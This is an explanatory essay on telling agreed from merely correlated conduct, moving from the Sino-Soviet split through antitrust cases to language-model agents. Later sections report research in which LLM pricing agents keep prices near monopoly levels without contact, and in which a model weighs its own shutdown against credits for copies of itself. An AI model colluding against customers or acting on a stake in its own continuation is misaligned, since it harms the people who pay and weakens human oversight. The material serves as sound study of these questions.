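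The idea that the split was staged had some precedent. In the 1920s Soviet security officers ran a fake monarchist underground, known as the Trust, that fooled Russian exiles and Western spies for years. Tennent Bagley, a retired CIA officer and friend of Angleton, complained in *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) that people who call Angleton paranoid end up treating real Soviet deceptions as imaginary. But the Trust needed only a few people to keep its secret, whereas a staged split would have required the leaders of several governments to keep the secret for decades, while officials and party members who didn't know acted as if the quarrel were real.

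The trouble with the theory was the way Golitsyn and Angleton treated evidence. When the communist leaders agreed on a common line in Moscow in November 1957, Golitsyn took this as proof that they were united. When they denounced each other a few years later, he took that as proof too. Probability theory does not allow this. An analyst's belief before looking must equal the average of the beliefs that he might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

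P(staged) = P(staged | quarrel) × P(quarrel) + P(staged | no quarrel) × P(no quarrel)

If a quarrel between Soviet and Chinese leaders would make an observer more confident that they were secretly coordinating, then the absence of a quarrel must make him less confident. If his confidence would rise in either case, he had made up his mind beforehand and learned nothing from what he saw.

If a staged quarrel would look the same as a real one, public insults give no reason to believe or reject the theory that the Sino-Soviet split was staged. Testing the theory requires an event that is much less likely in a staged quarrel. Acts that harm both sides are good candidates, because conspirators should stop when the harm to them outweighs what they hope to gain. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another in a series of border clashes. Suppose an analyst had given the theory a 5% chance,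 and thought such fighting had a 20% chance of happening in a real quarrel but only a 1% chance in a staged one. After the clashes, his estimate should fall to about 0.3%. If he insists that conspirators would have fought just as readily for the sake of appearances, it stays at 5%.

When Golitsyn saw aerial photographs of a huge Soviet buildup on the Chinese border, he said that they only showed how far the KGB would go to deceive its enemies, according to Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*, a popular account and a fairly weak source. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Angleton never explained exactly how Moscow planned to exploit the deception. This made the theory that the split was faked even harder to test, because nobody could judge what sacrifice would have been too great for Moscow to make.

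The claim that the split was staged could have been tested if its defenders had agreed in advance on what would count against it. Internal records from both governments have since made the claim very hard to believe. In September 1956, when Soviet and Chinese leaders were reconciling, according to Golitsyn, Mao told visiting Yugoslavs that he had "quarreled a lot" with Stalin in Moscow over the 1950 treaty. In 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that the Russians had never had faith in the Chinese people.

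Angleton's view remained a minority one at the CIA. When he arranged for Golitsyn to present it to a panel of experts on Sino-Soviet relations, most were unconvinced.

### Public talk and private estimates

Several historians say that many senior American officials did not believe the communist bloc was a monolith. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), and Gordon Chang, in *Friends and Enemies* (1990), used internal papers to show that officials privately expected divisions among the communist states and planned to exploit them. David Mayers made a similar case in *Cracking the Monolith* (1986). The National Security Council had endorsed this wedge strategy by December 1949.

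Even harsh treatment of China could be part of that strategy. At a conference in Bermuda in December 1953, Dulles, now secretary of state, told the British and French that constant pressure would force Beijing to ask for more help than Moscow could give, straining the alliance. An American who thought China was a Soviet puppet would have favored the same trade embargo and refusal to recognize Mao's government, so the policy is weak evidence of which view its makers held.

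Acheson's statements show that a single remark can be a poor guide to an official's view of the communist bloc. In January 1950 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that national communist parties were instruments of Russian foreign policy. But that same month he told the National Press Club that the Soviet Union was trying to annex parts of China, and in February he privately passed on reports that Mao was "highly dissatisfied" with Stalin's demands.

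Curt Cardwell, one of the scholars in the SHAFR debate, suspected that officials had exaggerated communist unity to win support from Congress. Selverstone agreed that Acheson knew how useful the image of a monolith was, as did Clark Clifford and George Elsey, who wrote an alarming report on the Soviet Union for President Truman in 1946. But he argued that Clifford and Elsey's view of Soviet communism was sincere, and that policymakers at the time had legitimate reasons to believe in a coordinated movement. He thinks many officials saw communists as both divisible and united. Kennan, for example, hoped to draw other communists away from Moscow but also assumed that all communist parties had an affinity for it.

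Gaddis and Chang are right that public speeches are weak evidence of belief. But some officials also described the bloc as united in private, and Ford quotes many of them. In a 1958 memorandum, Walter Robertson, the State Department's top official for the Far East, wrote that Chinese leaders "slavishly follow the twists and turns of Moscow-directed orthodoxy". In 1960 John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the National Security Council that he took the schism "with a grain of salt". That year President Eisenhower assured Chiang Kai-shek that he disagreed with nothing in Chiang's account of a united bloc, though he was Chiang's guest in Taipei and may have said so out of politeness.

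People can also expect a split someday and still fail to recognize it when it comes. Kennan had hoped for one since 1948. But when President Kennedy asked him in 1962 to comment on the new estimate, he predicted that Soviet-Chinese relations would improve, because the Cold War left the two governments little choice but to stay together. Llewellyn Thompson, who advised Kennedy on the Soviets in the missile crisis later that year, also thought the estimate exaggerated the likelihood of a break. On 18 July 1963 the CIA circulated a paper titled *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US* (1963). Thirteen days later McCone, who by then ran the agency, said he didn't think a final break would occur.

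### What late recognition cost

Seeing the communist bloc as unified led Americans to overlook messages that communist governments were sending each other. In January 1961 Khrushchev gave a speech promising to support "wars of national liberation". Kennedy took it as a challenge to the United States, and his administration drew up programs to train troops in counterinsurgency. In HuffPost's oral history *Two Shades of Red*, one participant recalls that some officials thought the speech might have had as much to do with China, which was competing with Moscow to lead revolutionary movements in the Third World. Even if they were right, the speech could still have committed Khrushchev to backing guerrillas against American allies, so the training programs were not necessarily a mistake.

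Vietnam is the largest and most disputed case. In January 1962, State Department planners began to discuss what a divided bloc might offer the United States. Ford writes that their initiatives came to nothing partly because the Soviet Union and China both supported North Vietnam, which seemed to prove that they were cooperating. In fact, some of this support came from their rivalry, since neither was willing to look less revolutionary than the other. In 1965, China refused to let the Soviet Union use airfields in southern China to help the North Vietnamese.

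Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that he and his colleagues had badly underestimated the nationalism in Ho Chi Minh's movement. But belief in a communist monolith was only one reason for fighting in Vietnam. American leaders also worried about their credibility with allies and about what voters would do to a president who lost another country to communism. Selverstone admits that it is hard to show that the image of a monolith significantly changed U.S. foreign policy.

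Misperception may also have delayed Nixon's opening to China, which came in 1971 and 1972, a decade after the intelligence agencies reached their conclusion about the split in December 1960. But it can explain only part of the delay. Democratic presidents were afraid of looking soft on communism after Republicans had blamed their party for "losing" China, and Nixon had no such problem. China also had to be willing to make a deal. The historian Chen Jian has argued from Chinese sources that there was no real chance of good relations even in 1949 and 1950, because Mao wanted a revolutionary foreign policy and saw the United States as its main enemy. In the early 1960s Mao was attacking Khrushchev for being too friendly to Washington. Even an American president who fully understood the split might have had little to offer Mao until 1969, when he had reason to fear a Soviet attack.

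## Rival firms whose prices move together

CIA analysts had to judge from newspapers and broadcasts whether Moscow and Beijing were acting together. Courts face a similar question about companies, but can order them to hand over their emails. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to fix prices break this law whatever the agreement's effect, but rivals who arrive at the same price separately do not. A court makes the unitary-actor error if it sees a conspiracy among firms that acted separately, and the opposite error if it misses a real one.

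### Why rivals can charge the same price without agreeing

Suppose that two shops sell similar drinks, which cost them $1 each. If shop A charges p and shop B charges r, A's daily sales are

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) ÷ [e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1]

and B's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. A shop that raises its price loses some customers to the other shop, and others stop buying drinks.

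| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.30 | $19.80 |

When both shops charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.93. If both charge $1.93, A can earn an extra $7.60 today by cutting its price to $1.66. But if B responds and both prices fall to $1.47, A loses $11.50 on every later day. Staying at $1.93 is better for A as long as it values tomorrow's profit at more than about 40% of today's (7.60 ÷ 19.10).

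The shops can therefore keep the high price without communicating, as long as each sees the other's price and expects a response to a cut. Lawyers call this *conscious parallelism* and economists call it *tacit collusion*. It doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of conduct described earlier, because the shops made no agreement but aren't acting independently either. Each chooses its price with the other's reaction in mind.

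Prices can also move together because rivals face the same change in costs. If the drinks start to cost both shops $1.20, the competitive price at both rises from $1.47 to about $1.65. The shops' conduct is correlated, but they are competing as hard as before.

### What American courts require

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb sued the film distributors because they had all refused to let it show new releases. The distributors said each had its own reasons to prefer the downtown cinemas. A jury believed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, ruling that parallel behavior alone does not prove an agreement.

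*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same idea at the start of a lawsuit. Customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company might have preferred to stay in its own territory even without an agreement. People who sue must allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' documents.

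The standard rises once both sides have gathered evidence. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers claimed that Japanese rivals had conspired for some twenty years to sell at low prices and drive them out of business. The Supreme Court said that evidence of a conspiracy must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. It was skeptical because the alleged plan required the Japanese firms to accept losses for decades with little prospect of recovering them, and because competition also produces low prices. In terms of Bayes' rule, a plan that makes little sense for its supposed participants has a low prior probability, so believing in it requires stronger evidence.

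Courts call the additional facts they look for *plus factors*. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, listed three: a motive to conspire, acts against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or messages. The second means conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. Refusing to undercut a rival might qualify, but the two shops did that without any agreement. The same court had conceded in a 2004 case about flat glass that the first two factors largely restate that the firms depend on one another. Evidence of contact is therefore usually the most informative of the three.

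Even an incriminating message can be ambiguous. In a 2015 case about the price of text messages, the plaintiffs had an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price increase "colusive" [sic]. He was writing to a colleague, not a competitor. Judge Richard Posner thought the executive could have meant tacit collusion, which is legal, and ruled for the phone companies.

### Algorithms that keep prices high without talking

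Experimenters can rule out communication between algorithms, which is hard for juries to do with executives. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues ruled it out in simulations using *Q-learning*, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each. Each simulated firm chose from 15 prices and had a record of only the previous period's prices. The simulations used the same demand formula as the two shops above.

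The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Calvano and his colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a single owner would earn. Two firms typically reached 70 to 90%. At 80%, each of the two shops would make $31.40 a day. In one representative setting, profit on this scale fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs also punished price cuts, though nobody had programmed them to. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several periods.

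These simulations show that firms can sustain high prices without communicating, but they are weaker evidence about real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which would be expensive for a real shop, and competitors could exploit the programs. Other researchers found that the results change substantially if the programs are designed to account for lower prices increasing sales.

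Language models can set prices without long training on the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two AI agents based on GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that its competitor was a computer.

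The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, with total profits close to what a single owner would earn. A business that copied its instructions from a template could get either result without intending it.

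To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' notes. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. It set substantially higher prices, so worry about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

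These agents wrote sentences like "avoid a price war" without any contact with a competitor. A prosecutor who found the same words in a manager's notes might treat them as a sign of conspiracy, but they are weaker evidence of an agreement there than they would be in a message to a competitor.

Both firms in the main experiment used the same model, which could explain some of the similarity in their prices. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that copies of one model tend to make the same choices even outside pricing. But Fish and colleagues got similar results when the firms used different pricing agents, when the market was noisier, and when the much newer GPT-5.2 set the prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extended the finding to firms that chose how much of several products to sell. The agents divided the market, each concentrating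 on some of the products.

Evidence from actual markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing algorithms. They had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

### The same hotel software in two courts

Competitors may also buy their pricing advice from the same company, as in the hotel cases. Cendyn sells software that forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends prices. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued Cendyn and the hotels that used its software, and the guests in the two cities got opposite results.

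The Ninth Circuit ended the Las Vegas case in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The guests originally claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. The trial judge found too little to support this, and the guests dropped that part of their appeal. They then argued only that the separate software licenses, taken together, had raised prices.

The court rejected this argument. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late checkout, but each would still want to take customers from the others. The guests who sued also had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said in a footnote that such a claim might have changed its analysis. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

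Three months later, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, which a trial judge had dismissed partly because it resembled the one in Las Vegas. Here the guests did claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The supplier is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. The trial judge thought the rim was missing. The appeals court thought the guests had alleged enough to suggest one:

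- Cendyn's software processed each hotel's confidential data along with its competitors', and Cendyn told the hotels that they would all benefit if everyone used it.
- The hotels accepted its recommended prices 90% of the time, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it.
- A Cendyn vice president encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.
- In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

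The last point is less decisive than it seems. It matters because a casino hotel makes most of its money from gambling, so it has reason to keep its rooms full. But those figures imply that room revenue rose by about 19% (0.95 × 1.25), so the hotels lost money overall only if the missing guests would have gambled away more than the hotels gained on rooms. American consumer prices also rose about 14% between those years. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and showed no clear trend in its prices, while its occupancy mostly rose. A new competitor could explain why the other hotels had more empty rooms, although it should also have pushed their prices down.

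The 90% figure in the Las Vegas case came from Cendyn's marketing, and nobody had established how often those hotels followed the software's recommendations.

The two appeals courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The Ninth Circuit considered whether separate licenses were illegal without an agreement among the hotels, while the Third Circuit considered whether the guests had plausibly alleged such an agreement. In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit also took the guests' claims as true, as courts must at that stage, so the hotels may still show that the claims are false.

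### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. Renters began suing it in 2022, and the Justice Department sued in August 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data to advise their competitors. The department also argued that competitors can violate antitrust law without communicating directly.

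RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. The settlement bars the company from marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. ProPublica reported that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

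On 15 October 2026 another judge gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay renters $359.9 million. The companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements don't cover RealPage itself, and the renters' claims against it continue, according to *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, on the Swedish news site Realtid. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) nevertheless treats the approval as the end of the case.

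Two other governments are still suing. In May 2026 a judge let New Jersey proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords because the state alleged that all but one of them had largely handed over their pricing decisions (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). A judge has canceled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

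The settlements don't establish whether the landlords agreed with one another, because a company may settle to keep incriminating evidence out of court or, even if innocent, to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### What a common supplier does

"They all used the same software" can describe quite different relationships:

| What the supplier does | How its customers are connected | How American law treats it |
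|---|---|---|
| Advises each customer from public data and that customer's own records | They share a cause (correlated conduct) | Lawful, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning |
| Uses one customer's confidential data to advise its competitors | Information passes between them through the supplier | The Third Circuit treats it as evidence of agreement, and the Justice Department as illegal in itself |
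| Gives advice that the customers have agreed to follow | They coordinate (agreed conduct) | Illegal price-fixing, even if they can override the advice |
| Sets prices that bind its customers | One company decides for all of them | The Ninth Circuit left this open where the customers have no agreement |

If the firms share a supplier, their prices are very unlikely to be independent, but that doesn't show that the firms agreed on them. The supplier may be knowingly raising prices across a whole market while each firm believes it has simply bought a good forecast, in which case the plan would be the supplier's alone.

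The software itself can provide evidence. Suppose both shops in the earlier example buy advice from one company, which recommends $1.93 to each. If the program is meant to find the most profitable price for A, taking B's price as given, it should recommend about $1.66 to A when B charges $1.93. A program that recommends $1.93 instead may be maximizing the two shops' combined profit, or it may predict that B would retaliate if A charged less. An expert with access to the code could check which, and could rerun the program without B's confidential data to see whether its advice to A changes.

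### Two ways for a court to be wrong

In a hypothetical set of 100 markets, competitors charge the same high price, and in 20 of those markets they have secretly agreed to do so. If a court used a loose test for agreement that detected 80% of the conspiracies and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent markets, it would punish 16 guilty groups of firms and 8 innocent ones. If it used a stricter test that detected 40% and wrongly flagged 2%, it would punish 8 guilty groups and one or two innocent ones. The stricter test is better only if punishing six or seven innocent groups does more harm than letting eight more conspiracies continue.

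Punishing innocent firms costs them money and can also discourage good business decisions. The Ninth Circuit warned that a hotel might choose a worse software product if buying the same one as its neighbor risked a lawsuit. Firms might also avoid matching a competitor's price cut. It is also hard to say what a court should order innocent firms to do differently. The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a judge can't sensibly tell a company to set prices as if its competitors didn't exist. Posner, then a law professor, replied in 1969 that firms choose to keep their prices high and would choose differently if the law punished them for it. He later accepted, as a judge in the text-message case, that the law doesn't punish firms for that choice.

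Excusing hidden agreements costs customers money and encourages firms to hide them better. Executives who know that courts look for emails and meetings could leave the coordination to a supplier. The pricing experiments show why this mistake is hard to avoid, since customers can pay nearly the full monopoly price even when firms have no agreement. Turner's objection may be weaker for algorithms, because a judge can order a company to change its program's instructions or data.

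The RealPage settlement does something like this by limiting the data that the software can use. The judge could approve it without deciding what any landlord had intended. Such limits help when a common supplier is the problem, but they would not stop landlords with a private agreement from carrying it out by telephone.

### What other observers can borrow

Some of this method works outside court. A government facing several hostile groups can ask, as the judges do, what each would have done acting alone. An act that would harm a group unless the others did the same is better evidence of coordination than an act that would have helped it anyway. The government can also look for a common supplier. Militias that fire the same model of rocket in the same month may have bought from the same state without taking orders from it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States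 had armed, financed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make it responsible for the abuses they committed. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

The rising standard of proof is also worth copying. A plausible allegation is enough to justify collecting more evidence, but the court requires much stronger evidence before it punishes anyone. In a crisis, this would mean sending more reconnaissance planes on a suspicion but requiring better evidence for an air strike.

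But the method depends largely on the court's power to compel evidence. Companies must hand over their records, and witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison. The Justice Department also offers immunity to the first cartel member who confesses, which gives each conspirator a reason to betray the others. American investigators couldn't question Khrushchev's generals in 1962, and China couldn't demand the CIA's target file in 1999. Governments rely instead on intercepted messages and defectors, and a defector such as Golitsyn doesn't risk prison if his theory is wrong.

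Courts can also take their time, because a company that has overcharged its customers can pay them back. The Atlantic City guests sued in 2023, and it took three years to establish that they could look for evidence.

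## Copies of one language model that act alike without contact

A bank, a hospital and an airline that have never dealt with one another may each run an agent on the same language model, and all three agents may react to the same event in the same way. Their conduct is correlated, like that of students who give the same wrong answer because their textbook had a misprint. These operators share more than hotels that buy the same price forecasts, because the model also makes the decisions.

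For any input, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Copies of the model calculate the same probabilities from the same input, so their answers differ only because the picks are random. If one answer is much more probable than the others, the copies will nearly always give it. Different models can also agree, since companies train them on similar text. Agents that have no contact can still receive the same inputs, such as a news story or a customer record.

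### How often models agree

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a color. They put each request to each model 50 times, and the model had no memory of its other answers. In one version of the task any valid answer would do. In the other two, the aim was to match a partner's answer or to differ from it. The researchers then calculated how often two answers agreed:

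| Who answered | Any answer would do | Aim was to match | Aim was to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When they had no reason to agree, copies of a model gave the same answer about four times as often as people did. They were also much worse than people at giving different answers when that was the aim, though not because they lacked other answers. When the researchers told a model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, its copies agreed only 12% of the time. Models also varied widely when the aim was to differ, with copies of Gemma 3 27B agreeing 93% of the time and copies of DeepSeek-R1 11%.

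Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models always agree when both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

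Comparison with a random baseline probably overstates how much of this agreement comes from shared training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to give them. But a few pairs agreed too often for that to be the explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An outsider therefore can't always tell from the names whether two deployments share a model.

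### Inputs that synchronize agents

An input can synchronize agents even if it has nothing to do with their task. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four. Each agent was a separate call to the same model and had no contact with the others. Each decided whether to participate, and the goal was for a third of the group to do so. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number written in digits and letters.

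OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. That is a sensible way for one agent to get a one-in-three chance of participating, and it works for a group if each agent has its own identifier. When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently at the same average rates, 19% and 22% of the groups, respectively, would have been unanimous.

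Agents with different identifiers can also act alike. Many computer systems generate identifiers that begin with the time of creation, and at present these all fall near the bottom of the range. When the researchers gave the agents different identifiers from the same millisecond, 95% of the GPT-6 Sol agents and 93% of the Gemini agents participated. Someone watching four agents with different identifiers act at once might well suspect an order, but they acted together because of the date encoded in their identifiers.

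Telling each agent to choose at random and independently of the others made unanimity less common, but 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Using models from two companies might not help much either, since GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90% of the time, but the researchers did not test mixed groups.

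Sharing a model was not enough to synchronize the agents in this task. Without any identifier, copies of GPT-6 Sol with identical prompts were unanimous in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected from independent choices. The agents made single decisions on invented tasks, and agents that use tools over many steps could behave differently. Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions in advance across their studies, and 21 failed.

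### A burst of 40

Even a weak correlation greatly changes what an observer should expect from a large group of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents, run by many operators, each have a 1% chance of probing a company's server on a given day. On average, 10 will probe it each day, but one day 40 do.

How surprising this is depends on the variance of the daily count. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the formula:

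Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of acting, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' actions. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the count typically is from its average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance | Standard deviation | How far 40 is above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 9.5 standard deviations |
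| 0.05 | 504 | 22.5 | 1.3 standard deviations |

If the agents act independently, the chance of 40 or more acting on a given day is less than one in a trillion. With a correlation of 0.05, such a day is fairly ordinary. Nobody would notice this correlation by watching two agents, because it only raises the chance that one acts on a day when the other does from 1% to about 6%. It has a large effect on the whole group because 1,000 agents form nearly 500,000 pairs.

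The exact chance of a burst depends on how the shared cause works. In one standard model, the beta-binomial, all the agents have the same chance of acting on a given day, and that chance varies from day to day. With the numbers above, 40 or more agents act on about 7.5% of days, and none act on about 47% of days. These long silences and sudden bursts look a lot like the behavior of a group waiting for a signal.

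Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the prior probability of an order is 5% and that an order would produce a burst this large 90% of the time. An observer who assumes the agents are otherwise independent will be practically certain that someone gave an order, while one who allows for a correlation of 0.05 will put the probability at about 39%.

The value 0.05 is only an illustration. In experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, when a group shared an identifier, the group's average error was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would produce, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. With private identifiers, the correlation was around zero. An observer who knows that agents share a model therefore still needs to know what inputs they share.

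A shared cause can also raise p, the agents' rate of acting, without making them act on the same occasions. This may be what happened in Mori and Johnson's own experiment. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource. They knew the number of agents, the amount available and recent demand, but they couldn't communicate. With four agents and two units available, groups of larger models requested more than two units in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would do so in 31.25%.

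Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike and so made their requests at the same times. Their evidence is fairly weak. They acknowledge that the runs differed in several ways besides model size. In groups whose agents all had the same personality prompt, the requests were nearly uncorrelated from round to round, and many of those agents asked too often. Three agents with an optimistic personality overloaded a supply of one unit in 89% of rounds, and three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time would overload it in about 90%. An observer who underestimates how often each agent asks will suspect coordination even when the agents' requests are uncorrelated.

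### Telling correlated from agreed conduct

Agents can't make an agreement without some channel between them, such as messages, a shared file or a web page where they leave notes. An investigator can look for one, but finding no messages proves little if some channels can't be checked. Finding a channel also doesn't show that the agents used it to make a plan.

The investigator can also give the same input to a fresh copy that has had no contact with the other agents. If the copy does what they did, no agreement is needed to explain their behavior. The investigator can then change the input. If the agents stop acting together once each has its own identifier, the shared identifier was probably the cause. If they still act together after the investigator has varied everything they had in common, contact becomes more likely.

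Copies tend to be good at matching each other's actions but bad at choosing different ones, so a division of labor is better evidence of contact than even many identical acts. It isn't proof, because numbering the agents can be enough to produce what look like assigned roles. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the four agents in each group, GPT-6 Sol's agent 1 participated in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in 100% and agent 4 in 34%.

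### Riedl's test for a real group

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a statistical test of whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals and tried it on a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react identically, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react in different, complementary ways.

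The test looks for *synergy*, which is information that several agents' choices provide together but that none of them provides alone. A hallway light with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. One of Riedl's measures of synergy is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

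V is the amount by which the group's total misses the target, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the ten agents' guesses, each measured as the difference from an equal share of the target. I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of the information provided by each agent's guess. Other measures cover pairs and triplets of agents.

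Riedl compared the results with scrambled versions of the same data. One version mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the other agents. Synergy that disappears in the scrambled data must have depended on which agent did what, or on when it acted relative to the others.

He ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions: the plain rules, the rules plus a personality for each agent, and the rules plus a personality and advice to think about what other agents might do. Pooling the groups, he found synergy under all three. The advice to think about others had the largest effect. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in groups given that advice, and those groups also showed the most consistent differences between agents. The groups'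 success rates did not differ significantly.

On the measure above, only about 3.5% of individual groups were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy came from combining hundreds of groups, so an investigator with records of a single group could conclude very little.

The test also can't establish whether the agents agreed on a plan. Riedl's agents developed complementary roles even though their only contact was through the feedback they all received. A low score doesn't rule out a central command either. If a commander tells 1,000 agents to do the same thing at the same moment, every agent's behavior carries the same information, and S subtracts that information 1,000 times. Riedl acknowledges that such redundancy can make the score negative even when synergy exists.

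### Why agents help one another

Agents that cooperate may have different motives for it, and the motive affects what they will do next. An agent that values another's success for its own sake should keep helping when their interests diverge. An agent that helps only because both want the same thing should stop. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, describe four experiments for separating such motives:

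- Vary whether future partners will learn what the agent did. If it helps more when they will, it is partly protecting its reputation.
- Let the agent give its partner something with little further use, such as a task the partner prefers, instead of money. Help in a one-off encounter is then harder to explain as an investment.
- Describe the partner in two ways that make no practical difference. If the agent treats the two differently, it probably cares who the partner is.
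- Describe the partner in ways that do make a practical difference. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the partner's usefulness is probably not why it helps.

Perrault and Wilder tried these designs in a simulation where models earned credits to pay for their own upkeep and chose how to divide credits and tasks with another model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave as much weight to its partner's credits as to its own if the prompt called the partner its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to get 10,000 credits for a continuation but almost never for a fork, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. It also gave away more credits when its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and publicity barely affected it, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its help was mostly not strategic.

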